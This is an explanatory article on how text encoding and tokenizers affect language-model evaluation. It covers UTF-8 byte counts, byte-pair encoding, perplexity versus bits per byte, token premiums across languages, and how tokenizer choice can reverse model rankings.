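# How text encoding and tokenizers distort comparisons of language models across languages and models

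## From written text to a model's score

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Researchers and developers compare models by how well they predict text from outside their training data, by their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), and by how often their safeguards hold against harmful requests. All three measures can depend on two steps that come before the model runs. A computer stores the text as bytes, and a program called a tokenizer cuts the bytes into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts, which are often words or pieces of words.

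Neither step treats all scripts and languages alike, and the second varies between developers. So drawing conclusions about the models from a difference in scores requires knowing, among other things, how much of the difference comes from the units of counting.

### Characters and bytes

The sentence "The perplexing cat sat on the mat." has 34 characters, counting the spaces and the full stop. Unicode, a catalogue of the world's writing systems, gives each character a number, and UTF-8, the encoding used by almost every web page, stores that number in one to four bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, so it can take 256 values.

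*UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) defines how UTF-8 stores each character as one to four bytes. Characters numbered 0 to 127 (unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation) keep the single byte they had in ASCII, an older American standard. Characters up to number 2,047 take two bytes, those up to 65,535 take three, and the rest take four. When a character takes more than one byte, the first byte begins with as many 1s as there are bytes, and every later byte begins with the bits 10, so software can find where each character starts. In hexadecimal, where each pair of digits is one byte, the Greek capital alpha is CE 91, the Japanese character 日 is E6 97 A5, and a rare Chinese character meaning "stump of tree" is F0 A3 8E B4.

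Every character in the cat sentence is ASCII, so its 34 characters take 34 bytes, starting with 84, 104 and 101 for T, h and e. Only English and a few other languages have this one-to-one match. Text in other languages has more bytes than characters, sometimes three times as many.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Some models read text one byte at a time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained models whose whole vocabulary is the 256 byte values. An ordinary token holds about four bytes, so a byte model has to process roughly four times as many positions for the same text. Most developers prefer a tokenizer with a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces, usually chosen by byte-pair encoding.

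Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted byte-pair encoding, a data-compression technique, to help translation systems handle words missing from a fixed word list. The procedure starts with single characters as its vocabulary. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary is the starting symbols plus one new symbol per merge.

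"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" prints a short program with a toy word list in which *low* appears five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times, each followed by an end mark. The pair *e*–*s* occurs nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. It ties with two other pairs as the most frequent, and the program merges it into *es*. The next merges make *est*, then *est* with the end mark, then *lo*, then *low*. These five merges grow the vocabulary from 11 symbols to 16. The tokenizer then splits *lowest*, a word absent from the list, into two tokens, *low* and *est* with the end mark. In general, this method keeps frequent strings whole and splits rare words into smaller pieces from its vocabulary.

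Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) started the merging from bytes instead of characters in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. Covering all of Unicode would have taken more than 130,000 starting symbols, whereas bytes need only 256. Any text can be written as bytes, so such a model can assign a probability to any text. Unrestricted merging also filled vocabulary slots with separate entries for *dog.*, *dog!* and *dog?*, so Radford and colleagues blocked merges between different categories of character, with an exception for spaces.

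That exception is why many English tokens begin with a space. The notebook *BPE Tokenization using tiktoken* shows GPT-4's tokenizer splitting the cat sentence into nine tokens: *The*, *perplex*, *ing*, *cat*, *sat*, *on*, *the*, *mat* and the full stop, with each space attached to the front of the next word. The sentence averages 3.8 characters per token, close to OpenAI's rule of thumb of four for English in *What are tokens and how to count them*.

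Two tokenizers may well split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), "2 + 2 = 4" is five tokens with GPT-3's tokenizer and seven with GPT-4's, because GPT-4's separates each digit from the space before it.

Tokenizers merge sequences that are frequent in their training text, so a script that rarely appears there gets few merges. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, gives the example of the Devanagari letter न, stored as the three bytes E0 A4 A8. If the training text contained too little Devanagari for those bytes to merge, the letter reaches the model as three tokens. Engineers call this byte fallback. Some tokenizers keep characters whole and use bytes only for characters missing from their vocabulary. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) explains that in a fully byte-level tokenizer, a token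 can begin or end in the middle of a character, and the model sometimes outputs bytes that do not form valid text.

Fallback is rare on average. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026) reports that single-byte tokens for non-ASCII text make up about 0.2% of all tokens in Qwen3.8, a Chinese model. The main triggers are rare Chinese characters, Korean syllables without their own token, emoji, and scripts that the vocabulary does not cover. The average does not represent text in these uncovered scripts, nearly all of which is encoded as single bytes.

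### Surprisal and the length of a compressed file

To score a text, an evaluator runs the model over it and records, at each position, the probability the model gave to the actual next token. One pass is enough for the whole text (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). The table below shows this for the cat sentence, using invented probabilities that are all powers of two to keep the arithmetic easy.

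| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| perplex | 1/16,384 | 14 |
| ing | 1/2 | 1 |
| cat | 1/256 | 8 |
| sat | 1/16 | 4 |
| on | 1/2 | 1 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| mat | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |
| All nine | 1/2³⁶ | 36 |

The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, about one in 69 billion. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the nine surprisals add up to the total surprisal of the sequence, 36 bits. Many papers call this total the sequence- or sentence-level negative log-likelihood.

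(Strictly, it belongs to the sentence *cut in this way*. The vocabulary also contains single letters, so other cuts could spell the same sentence. Evaluators normally score only the canonical segmentation, the one the tokenizer itself produces.)

Those 36 bits are also almost exactly the size of the file produced by compressing the sentence with the model's help. The method is arithmetic coding, which *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes as the repeated narrowing of an interval. It starts with the line from 0 to 1 and divides it into one slice per token in the vocabulary, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the slice for *The*, which is a sixteenth of the line, divides that slice using the model's probabilities for the second token, and keeps the tiny part for *perplex*. After nine tokens the remaining slice is 1/2³⁶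 wide, and any number inside it identifies the sentence. Writing down such a number takes about 36 binary digits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits. A receiver with the same model can redraw the slices and use the number to recover the tokens. Without compression, the sentence takes 34 × 8 = 272 bits.

Training lowers this same quantity, so the standard way of training a language model already aims for maximum compression, as Delétang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) measured compression on a megabyte of English news published a year after the release of the Qwen3 models. The common compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of the original text. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80, and one with 14 billion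 needed 0.60. On *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language, the larger model needed 1.87.

This comparison is somewhat misleading because the receiver needs the model too. When Greene included the small model's weights in the compressed size, its figure for the news articles rose from 0.80 to about 4,800 bits per byte. Prediction scores leave the weights out. Compression is useful here because it explains total surprisal without referring to tokens, since a file's length is measured in bits however many tokens the tokenizer split the text into.

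### Five scores from one sum

Total surprisal grows with the length of the text, so nearly everyone divides it by something. Let $S$ be the total surprisal of a text in bits, and let the text have $n$ tokens, $c$ characters and $b$ bytes. *Apples to Apples* (2026), a study of how to compare models across languages, sets these scores side by side in one notation:

| Score | Formula | The cat sentence |
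|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | $S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$ | 36 bits |
| Loss per token | $S / n$ | 36/9 = 4 bits |
| Perplexity | $2^{S/n}$ | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Bits per character | $S / c$ | 36/34 ≈ 1.06 |
| Bits per byte | $S / b$ | 36/34 ≈ 1.06 |

Papers usually give the loss per token in nats, which use the natural logarithm. Four bits are 2.77 nats, and perplexity is then $e^{2.77}$, which is 16 again. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity grows exponentially with loss, one more bit of loss per token would double it to 32.

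The numerator is $S$ every time, so anyone who knows the counts can convert one score into another. Biderman and colleagues give the most useful conversion:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{n}{b} \times \log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

For the cat sentence that is 9/34 × 4, or 1.06. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, put the difference between the two counts neatly: the byte count belongs to the text and the token count to the tokenizer. (They also dispute the common belief that this makes bits per byte neutral between tokenizers.)

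Published results mix these units. In a single row of the GPT-2 paper, the largest model has a perplexity of 35.76 on one dataset, 0.93 bits per byte on a second and 0.98 bits per character on a third. Even "perplexity" is ambiguous there, because Radford and colleagues divided by each dataset's usual unit, often a word, rather than by GPT-2's own tokens. Dividing the cat sentence's 36 bits by its seven words gives 5.14 bits per word and a perplexity of 35, compared with 16 per token, from the same model's predictions. A reader who found these two figures in separate papers, both labelled perplexity, could easily think the model with the score of 35 was much worse.

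English text usually has as many bytes as characters, but the Japanese birthday greeting お誕生日おめでとう, another of OpenAI's examples, has 9 characters and 27 bytes. GPT-3's tokenizer cuts it into 14 tokens, GPT-4's into 9 and GPT-4o's into 8, and all three split the character 誕 across two tokens. Suppose three models, one with each tokenizer, all assign the greeting a total surprisal of 36 bits (again an invented figure). They would compress it to files of the same size, and each would score 4 bits per character and 1.33 bits per byte. The per-character score is three times the per-byte score only because UTF-8 uses three bytes for each of these characters.

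Their losses per token, though, are 2.57, 4 and 4.5 bits, which give perplexities of 5.9, 16 and 22.6. By perplexity, the first model looks nearly four times as good as the last because its tokenizer splits Japanese into the most tokens. The totals are equal by construction in this example, so the whole gap comes from how the tokenizers split the text. Real models also differ in their totals, and a published perplexity mixes the two effects in one number.

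## How many bytes, characters and tokens the same content takes

The three models in the Japanese example read the same greeting. Two languages share no text, only content: a passage and its translation, together called parallel text. The two versions usually differ in length, and the size of the difference depends on whether one counts characters, bytes or tokens. Three ratios keep these counts apart. Let $c$, $b$ and $n$ be the numbers of characters, bytes and tokens that the same content takes in language $\ell$ and in English, the usual reference:

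$$\text{length ratio} = \frac{c_\ell}{c_{\text{en}}} \qquad \text{byte premium} = \frac{b_\ell}{b_{\text{en}}} \qquad \text{token premium} = \frac{n_\ell}{n_{\text{en}}}$$

The length ratio depends on the language and its writing system. The byte premium also depends on how many bytes UTF-8 uses for each character. The token premium depends on the tokenizer as well, so a language has a different token premium for each tokenizer.

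Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured all three on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that human translators put into 200 languages. Some of their results, with English as 1:

| Language | Characters | Bytes | Tokens (GPT-2) | Tokens (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.18 | 1.19 | 2.01 | 1.64 |
| Bulgarian | 1.04 | 1.89 | 5.51 | 2.64 |
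| Standard Arabic | 0.88 | 1.60 | 4.40 | 3.04 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.21 | 1.91 |
| Japanese | 0.44 | 1.27 | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| Burmese | 1.24 | 3.51 | 16.89 | 11.70 |
| Shan (Myanmar) | 1.42 | 3.94 | 18.76 | 15.05 |

The same content takes a third as many characters in Chinese as in English, slightly fewer bytes, and nearly twice as many GPT-4 tokens. Whether the Chinese text is longer or shorter depends on the unit, so any comparison of length should state which one it uses.

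### Bytes by script

The byte premium is the length ratio multiplied by the relative number of bytes per character, which mostly follows the script:

| Bytes per character | Characters |
|---|---|
| 1 | Unaccented Latin letters, ASCII digits and punctuation |
| 2 | Common accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Armenian, Hebrew, Arabic |
| 3 | Devanagari, Khmer, Burmese, Tibetan, Korean, Japanese, most Chinese characters |
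| 4 | Rare Chinese characters, most emoji |

Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, so Bulgarian's byte premium is almost double its length ratio, but not quite, because spaces and most punctuation still take one byte. Burmese and Shan use three-byte characters and also need more characters than English. Chinese characters take three bytes too, but Chinese needs few enough of them to offset this. Shan, at the top of the range, takes 4.5 times as many bytes as Cantonese, at the bottom.

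*From Bytes to Subwords* (Van der Goot, 2026) uses the word for "children" to show how character and byte counts differ across languages. English *children* has eight characters and eight bytes, Danish *børn* has four characters and five bytes, Ukrainian *діти* has four characters and eight bytes, and Chinese 孩子们 has three characters and nine bytes.

Van der Goot argues that UTF-8 is a poor fit for language models because it is inefficient and unfair between languages. Its designers wanted coverage and compatibility with ASCII, so they gave the one-byte codes to Latin characters and to control codes, many of which are obsolete. To estimate the waste, van der Goot sampled 10,000 characters from each of 1,742 combinations of language and script. UTF-8 stored the whole sample in 34.1 million bytes. Giving the shortest codes to the most frequent characters reduced this by about 10%, to 30.5 million.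 A second proposal uses the first byte to identify the script, after which 150 of Unicode's 175 scripts need only one more byte per character. Both encodings are proofs of concept, and van der Goot did not train language models on them.

### What counts as a character

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, and software normally counts characters by counting code points. This count can differ from the number of characters a reader sees. The letter é can be a single code point, stored in two bytes (C3 A9), or a plain *e* followed by a separate accent, which takes two code points and three bytes (65 CC 81). The two look identical on the screen. Some combinations of letters and marks have no single code point. For example, one Shan word for "you" consists of a consonant and three marks, which take four code points, 12 bytes and nine GPT-4 tokens, while English *you* takes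 three bytes and one token.

The choice of form therefore changes the denominator of both bits per character and bits per byte. Unicode normalization removes the ambiguity by converting all text to one form. NFC joins a letter and its accent into one character, NFD separates them, and two other standards also merge equivalent characters, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2. Van der Goot examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that 242 applied NFC and nine applied another standard.

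Earlier researchers had recommended consistent normalization. Van der Goot objects that it discards information, because people's keyboards and input methods produce different forms, which can be a clue to the language. To test this, van der Goot trained a simple classifier to recognize 2,307 languages from short runs of characters, using ten splits of the data. Accuracy averaged 91.75% on the original text and 91.70% on text in NFC, and it was higher on the original text in all ten splits.

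The effect is consistent but tiny, and the classifier was not a language model. Van der Goot also cites a study in which normalization slightly improved the grammatical analysis of Hindi, and recommends normalizing only where it helps, or normalizing only part of the training data so that a model learns to handle both forms. Evaluators can choose any form, but their byte and character counts will be comparable only if they use the same form for every model and state which one it is.

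### Token premiums, then and now

Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer needed the most tokens for Shan, 15 times as many as for the same content in English. Even the languages that needed the fewest tokens after English, such as Portuguese, took about 50% more. Multilingual tokenizers had smaller gaps on average, but the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, still took 12.7 times as many tokens for Santali, a language of India, as for English. Developers could give some of the vocabulary used for English to other languages with little effect on English token counts. Petrov and colleagues calculated that English text would take only 10% more tokens with a third of GPT-4's vocabulary.

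OpenAI's next tokenizer had twice the vocabulary. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared the two on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The premium fell from 5.41 to 1.53 for Hindi and from 9.55 to 2.31 for Tamil, but only from 9.99 to 6.76 for Amharic.

Câmara's figure for Vietnamese with GPT-4's tokenizer looks odd. It is a premium of 4.45, against 2.45 in the data of Petrov and colleagues, although the two sets of results are close for Spanish, German and Japanese. Vietnamese often puts two accents on one vowel. If the Declaration's Vietnamese text stores those accents as separate characters, that alone could account for much of the gap.

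The tokenizers of current models still vary widely. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations:

| Tokenizer | French | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Claude, generation 5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
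| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Mistral | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

The first row probably holds for GPT-6 as well. Willison (2026) reports an experiment in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 series, all returned a count of 44,794 tokens, though OpenAI had not confirmed that they share a tokenizer. Mistral, a French company, has the lowest premium for French and by far the highest for Khmer, the language of Cambodia. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, encodes Chinese in fewer tokens than English. The token premium for Khmer ranges from 2.4 to 14.3, depending on the model.

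Because a premium is a ratio to the English token count, it can also fall when English takes more tokens. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) records Anthropic's announcement that its new tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. Tests in the blog post *opus 4.7* (2026) found a 31% increase for English prose and no change for Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. If a language's count is unchanged, a premium of 2.0 drops to 1.53. Similarly, in Serval's counts for a second set of parallel sentences, the later Claude tokenizer has a slightly lower French premium than DeepSeek's (1.42 against 1.46), yet it splits the French text into 52,059 tokens, while DeepSeek's produces 33,695.

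Token counts can also be low because the tokenizer cannot encode the text. Some older tokenizers have no byte fallback and replace whatever they do not cover with a single "unknown" token. Petrov and colleagues left out any language in which this happened to more than 10% of the characters, and Câmara left out the affected results for a Brazilian tokenizer that lost up to half of some texts. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, an older Google model, encodes Shan more than twice as efficiently as English, while GPT-2's needs 19 times as many tokens for Shan as for English. Unknown tokens are the most likely explanation for the BERT result.

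### Tokenizers trained in the same way

A likely reason some languages need so many more tokens is the makeup of the tokenizer's training text. Serval trained several tokenizers on parliamentary debates, changing only the share of French. Raising that share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further helped little, and at the highest share the premium fell to about 0.75 only because the tokenizer handled English so badly.

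The share of training text does not fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on 300 MB of text in a single language, with the same software and matching vocabulary sizes. They counted the tokens that each tokenizer needed for the FLORES sentences in its own language. The counts varied widely across languages, both for byte-pair encoding and for Unigram, a method that starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it.

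UTF-8's extra bytes were not the main reason some languages needed more tokens. Giving languages with high byte premiums proportionally more training text made no measurable difference, and languages even needed about 4% fewer tokens for each additional point of byte premium. When a tokenizer is trained on enough text in a script, its merges compensate for most of the extra bytes. The huge premiums for Shan and Burmese in GPT-4's tokenizer therefore come more from missing merges than from UTF-8 itself.

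Arnett and colleagues next looked for features that predict the token count. With vocabularies of 65,536 tokens, three stood out:

| Feature | Share of variance it explains alone |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the tokens in the training text and the test text | 24% |
| Average length of the tokens used in the test text | 17% |
| Proportion of spaces in the test text | 16% |

Together, the three explain only 30%, because they overlap. These are correlations, so Arnett and colleagues tried changing each feature to see whether the differences shrank.

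To test the effect of the overlap, Arnett and colleagues retrained tokenizers on parallel text for seven languages with especially high token counts, including Khmer, Maltese and Japanese. Token counts fell by about 1% on average, mostly at the smallest vocabulary size. They conclude that the training text does not drive the differences. However, the test was weak because the new training text was meant to increase the overlap and did not measurably do so.

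After looking at token length, Arnett and colleagues turned to vocabulary size, because a larger vocabulary has room for longer tokens. Enlarging every vocabulary equally lowered all the token counts but left the spread between languages about as wide as before. To choose a different size for each language, they fitted a curve of its token count against vocabulary size, read off the size that should give a chosen target count, and trained a new tokenizer at that size. This brought the counts much closer together, though for some combinations, such as Telugu, Khmer and German, no vocabulary size gives all of them the same count. The counts were closest at a target of 69,000 tokens, but reaching it meant giving small vocabularies to languages that compress well, so their text took more tokens than necessary.

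Most tokenizers split text at spaces first and never merge across them, so a text has at least as many tokens as space-separated words. One FLORES sentence, about a printable diagnostic chip, has 43 words in English, 44 in Scottish Gaelic and 28 in Finnish. A tokenizer of this kind needs at least 44 tokens for the Gaelic version, however much Gaelic it was trained on, but could encode the Finnish version in as few as 28. This may also be why languages in Latin script had higher token counts in this experiment than those in Cyrillic and most other scripts, the reverse of the usual pattern in commercial tokenizers.

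The remedy is a "superword" tokenizer, which learns 90% of its vocabulary in the ordinary way and then allows merges across spaces for the rest. These tokenizers used fewer tokens at all six vocabulary sizes Arnett and colleagues tried. They also narrowed the spread between languages, significantly at the four smallest sizes. According to the fitted curves, combining superwords with a separate vocabulary size for each language should narrow the spread further, but Arnett and colleagues did not train such tokenizers.

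Some differences remained after both remedies. The length ratio still predicted the token count, and the number of bytes per character predicted it more weakly, so UTF-8 may still have a small effect. The FLORES sentences in other languages are translations from English, and translation may add some tokens. Arnett and colleagues did not train any language models, so they did not test whether a high premium harms a model or only makes it slower and more expensive to run.

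### Why a sample of fixed size is not the same content

Arnett and colleagues could give every language 300 MB of training text because they measured the result on parallel sentences. Test text with a fixed number of bytes, however, can hold different amounts of content in different languages. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compares seven tokenizers on 2 MB of web text in each of 100 languages. If the byte premiums from FLORES apply to this text, 2 MB of Burmese holds about as much content as 0.57 MB of English, and 2 MB of Cantonese about as much as 2.3 MB of English. Gubler acknowledges that the fixed budget "represents different amounts of text across languages" and advises comparing tokenizers only within one language, where they all process the same sample.

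Ignoring that advice can reverse a result. Tokka-Bench's main score is bytes per token, where higher means more efficient. For Hindi, it rises from 1.7 with GPT-2's tokenizer to 9.3 with Gemma 3's, which is a real improvement. English averages about four or five bytes per token, so by this score Gemma 3 appears to encode Hindi about twice as efficiently as English. But on Serval's parallel text, Gemma 3 needs 34% more tokens for Hindi than for English. The Hindi score is high mainly because Devanagari letters take three bytes each. Arnett and colleagues reject bytes per token for comparisons between languages for this reason, though *MUTANT* (2025), a recipe for designing multilingual tokenizers, calls it a "language-agnostic" measure of efficiency.

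Comparing the same number of characters in each language does not solve the problem. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measures tokens per character on about 50,000 characters of Wikipedia in each of 15 languages, and finds that GPT-2's tokenizer uses 8.8 times as many for Japanese as for English. In the data of Petrov and colleagues, the same tokenizer uses only 3.0 times as many tokens for Japanese as for English to encode the same content. Japanese fits the same content into fewer than half as many characters as English, which a per-character ratio does not account for.

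Counting tokens per word, often called fragmentation or fertility, fails in a similar way. *The African Language Tax* (2026) calls the ratio of two such averages a "premium". With the GPT-5 family's tokenizer, French has 1.44 tokens per word and English has 1.22. The ratio is 1.18, well below the token premium of 1.36 that Serval measured, and it ignores the additional words that French translations tend to use. Words are also hard to compare across languages. Chinese does not put spaces between them, and Arnett and colleagues note that a single Inuktitut word can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus".

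Counting a unit that translation leaves unchanged avoids this problem. *TokEval* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating tokenizers, recommends counting lines of parallel text, in which each original line is translated as one line, so every language has the same number of lines. Results still vary somewhat with the translator. Using one tokenizer, Câmara got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two independent Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Declaration.

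## Comparing models on the same text: loss per token and bits per byte

Comparing two models on the same text keeps the content, script and number of bytes constant, but the models' tokenizers may still split the text differently. That difference can be enough to change which model scores better.

### A reversal in Telugu

Pulipaka (2026), in *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages*, trained five small models on Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam. Four were each trained on one language, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The fifth was trained on all four languages, with a shared vocabulary of 64,000. On the Telugu test text, the multilingual model has better (lower) perplexity than the Telugu-only model, 39.70 against 42.34, but worse (higher) bits per byte, 0.409 against 0.373.

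These four figures are enough to find the cause. Dividing bits per byte by the base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the tokens per byte:

$$\text{Telugu model: } \frac{0.373}{\log_2 42.34} = \frac{0.373}{5.40} = 0.069 \qquad \text{multilingual model: } \frac{0.409}{\log_2 39.70} = \frac{0.409}{5.31} = 0.077$$

The shared tokenizer cuts the same Telugu text into about 12% more tokens. Each token has 1.7% less surprisal on average, so the total surprisal is about 10% higher. To equal the other model's total, the multilingual model would have needed a perplexity of about 29. The shared tokenizer's tokens are shorter, but its token sequences are longer. Pulipaka also blames the tokenizer, but mistakenly writes that it "produces shorter, 'cheaper' token sequences per byte".

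The same calculation works for the other three languages. In each pair of scores, the first belongs to the single-language model.

| Language | Perplexity | Bits per byte | Extra tokens with the shared tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 42.34 / 39.70 | 0.373 / 0.409 | 12% |
| Tamil | 50.80 / 43.98 | 0.359 / 0.385 | 11% |
| Kannada | 52.13 / 53.39 | 0.382 / 0.430 | 12% |
| Malayalam | 30.64 / 37.81 | 0.315 / 0.361 | 8% |

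The same reversal occurs in Tamil. In Kannada, the same model does better on both measures, but its lead is 0.6% in loss per token and 13% in bits per byte.

The experiment does not settle whether training on a single language is better. The multilingual model's training collapsed partway through, so Pulipaka tested a version saved after the first of three planned passes over the data. Pulipaka also cut every test line at 1,024 tokens, which is roughly 14,800 bytes of Telugu with one tokenizer and 13,300 with the other, so the two models were scored on slightly different text for any longer line. But the two scores disagree regardless of why one model predicted better.

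### Two meanings of "tokenizer-independent"

Researchers often recommend bits per byte because it is "tokenizer-independent" or "tokenizer-agnostic". It divides total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so two models' scores on the same text are in the same unit and rank the models by total surprisal. But the tokenizer can still affect the total surprisal, so a difference between two scores may not come from the models alone.

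In spring 2026, OpenAI ran a public contest called Parameter Golf. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a language model that fit, together with its code, into 16 MB. The contest ranked entries by bits per byte on a fixed sample of English web text. In *Parameter Golf*, a study of the submissions, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) call bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic" because it puts models with different vocabularies on one scale.

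They also list a larger vocabulary among the techniques associated with better scores. Moving from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens raised the average token length from about 2.4 bytes to 3.7. If the loss per token had stayed the same, that alone would have cut bits per byte by 35%. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the real gain was smaller. The 351 submissions with the larger vocabulary scored 0.115 bits per byte lower on average than the rest, though many of them also used other late improvements. If the score had been independent of the tokenizer in the second sense, participants would have had little hope of improving it with a new one.

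A tokenizer can also affect predictions by changing how much text fits in the model's context. A model reads a limited number of tokens at a time, and a window of 1,024 tokens covers about 2,500 bytes with the smaller vocabulary and 3,800 with the larger. The contest's baseline program scored the text in separate blocks, so the first tokens of each block had almost nothing before them. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that overlapping windows, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context, lowered the same model's score by 0.032. Biderman and colleagues also warn that separate blocks skew comparisons in favour of models with longer contexts.

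### Scoring models that have learned nothing

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested the second meaning directly. If a metric measured only what models have learned, then untrained models should all get the same score. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each token has a surprisal of $\log_2 V$ bits. Its loss per token is therefore also $\log_2 V$, which makes the model with the smallest vocabulary look best. Its bits per byte are

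$$\frac{n}{b} \times \log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor, because the text needs fewer tokens, and raises the second. Schaeffer and Koyejo built a byte-pair tokenizer from 10 GB of English web text, then counted the tokens in a separate 1 GB at every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million. Three points on the resulting curve show what happens (the bytes per token follow from the other columns):

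| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

Early merges join very common sequences, so they shorten the text more than later merges, which join rarer ones. Between the second and third rows, the loss per token rises by 37%, but the average token gets only 13% longer. The score is lowest with a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens, so a model with that vocabulary scores better than models with the other vocabularies, even though none of them has been trained.

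Real models start from random weights, so their initial predictions are not perfectly uniform. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate that, in one example with a common method of setting those weights, this adds 0.0045 bits to a loss of 15 bits per token.

The best vocabulary size varies with the text:

| Text | Vocabulary with the lowest score | Bits per byte there |
|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 |
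| French | 26,977 | 3.32 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 |
| Program code | 8,271 | 4.25 |
| Chinese | No minimum found up to 1,048,576 | 3.21 at the end |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, since the texts and their bytes differ. Hindi's optimum is probably so small because this tokenizer followed GPT-2's rule against merging different categories of character. Unicode classes most Devanagari vowel signs as marks rather than letters, so the rule separates them from their consonants. This would explain why tokens only lengthened from about 3.5 to 4.0 bytes as the Hindi vocabulary grew from 504 to 262,144.

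An untrained model's score also depends on how the vocabulary was built. It differs by 0.88 bits per byte between two published English tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one ordinary and one that merges across spaces. With vocabularies of about a million tokens, the two methods differ by 1.74 bits per byte.

Gaps this large cannot carry over in full to trained models, whose total scores on English text are often around 1 bit per byte or less. During training, a model can learn much of what a better vocabulary would have supplied at the start. The test therefore shows that the tokenizer affects the score, but not how much of that effect remains after training.

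### The tokenizer and the model as a pair

This head start comes from the text used to build the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding turns frequent strings into single tokens, so even a model that chooses tokens at random produces ordinary words more often than random bytes would. Schaeffer and Koyejo compare this with a tokenizer that isn't built from any text and cuts its input into blocks of $k$ bytes. It has $256^k$ possible tokens, so an untrained model's loss is $8k$ bits per token, which is exactly 8 bits per byte for every $k$.

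The head start can be defended as a real saving in code length. Even with an untrained model, arithmetic coding at 3.24 bits per byte would shrink the English text to about 40% of its original size. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept this reading, writing that "the model has learned nothing, but the tokenizer-model pair has". They agree that bits per byte measures how well the pair encodes a text.

Developers release a model together with its tokenizer, and users cannot get one without the other, so a comparison of released systems should include the tokenizer's contribution. That contribution is a problem when someone uses the score to judge the network, the training data or the training method alone, or to set a common limit on developers' training. The tokenizer is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the measured result.

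No cleverer formula can remove the difficulty entirely. Schaeffer and Koyejo name three properties that a fair metric should have:

1. With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
2. Two pairs that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they cut it.
3. Untrained models get the same score with every tokenizer.

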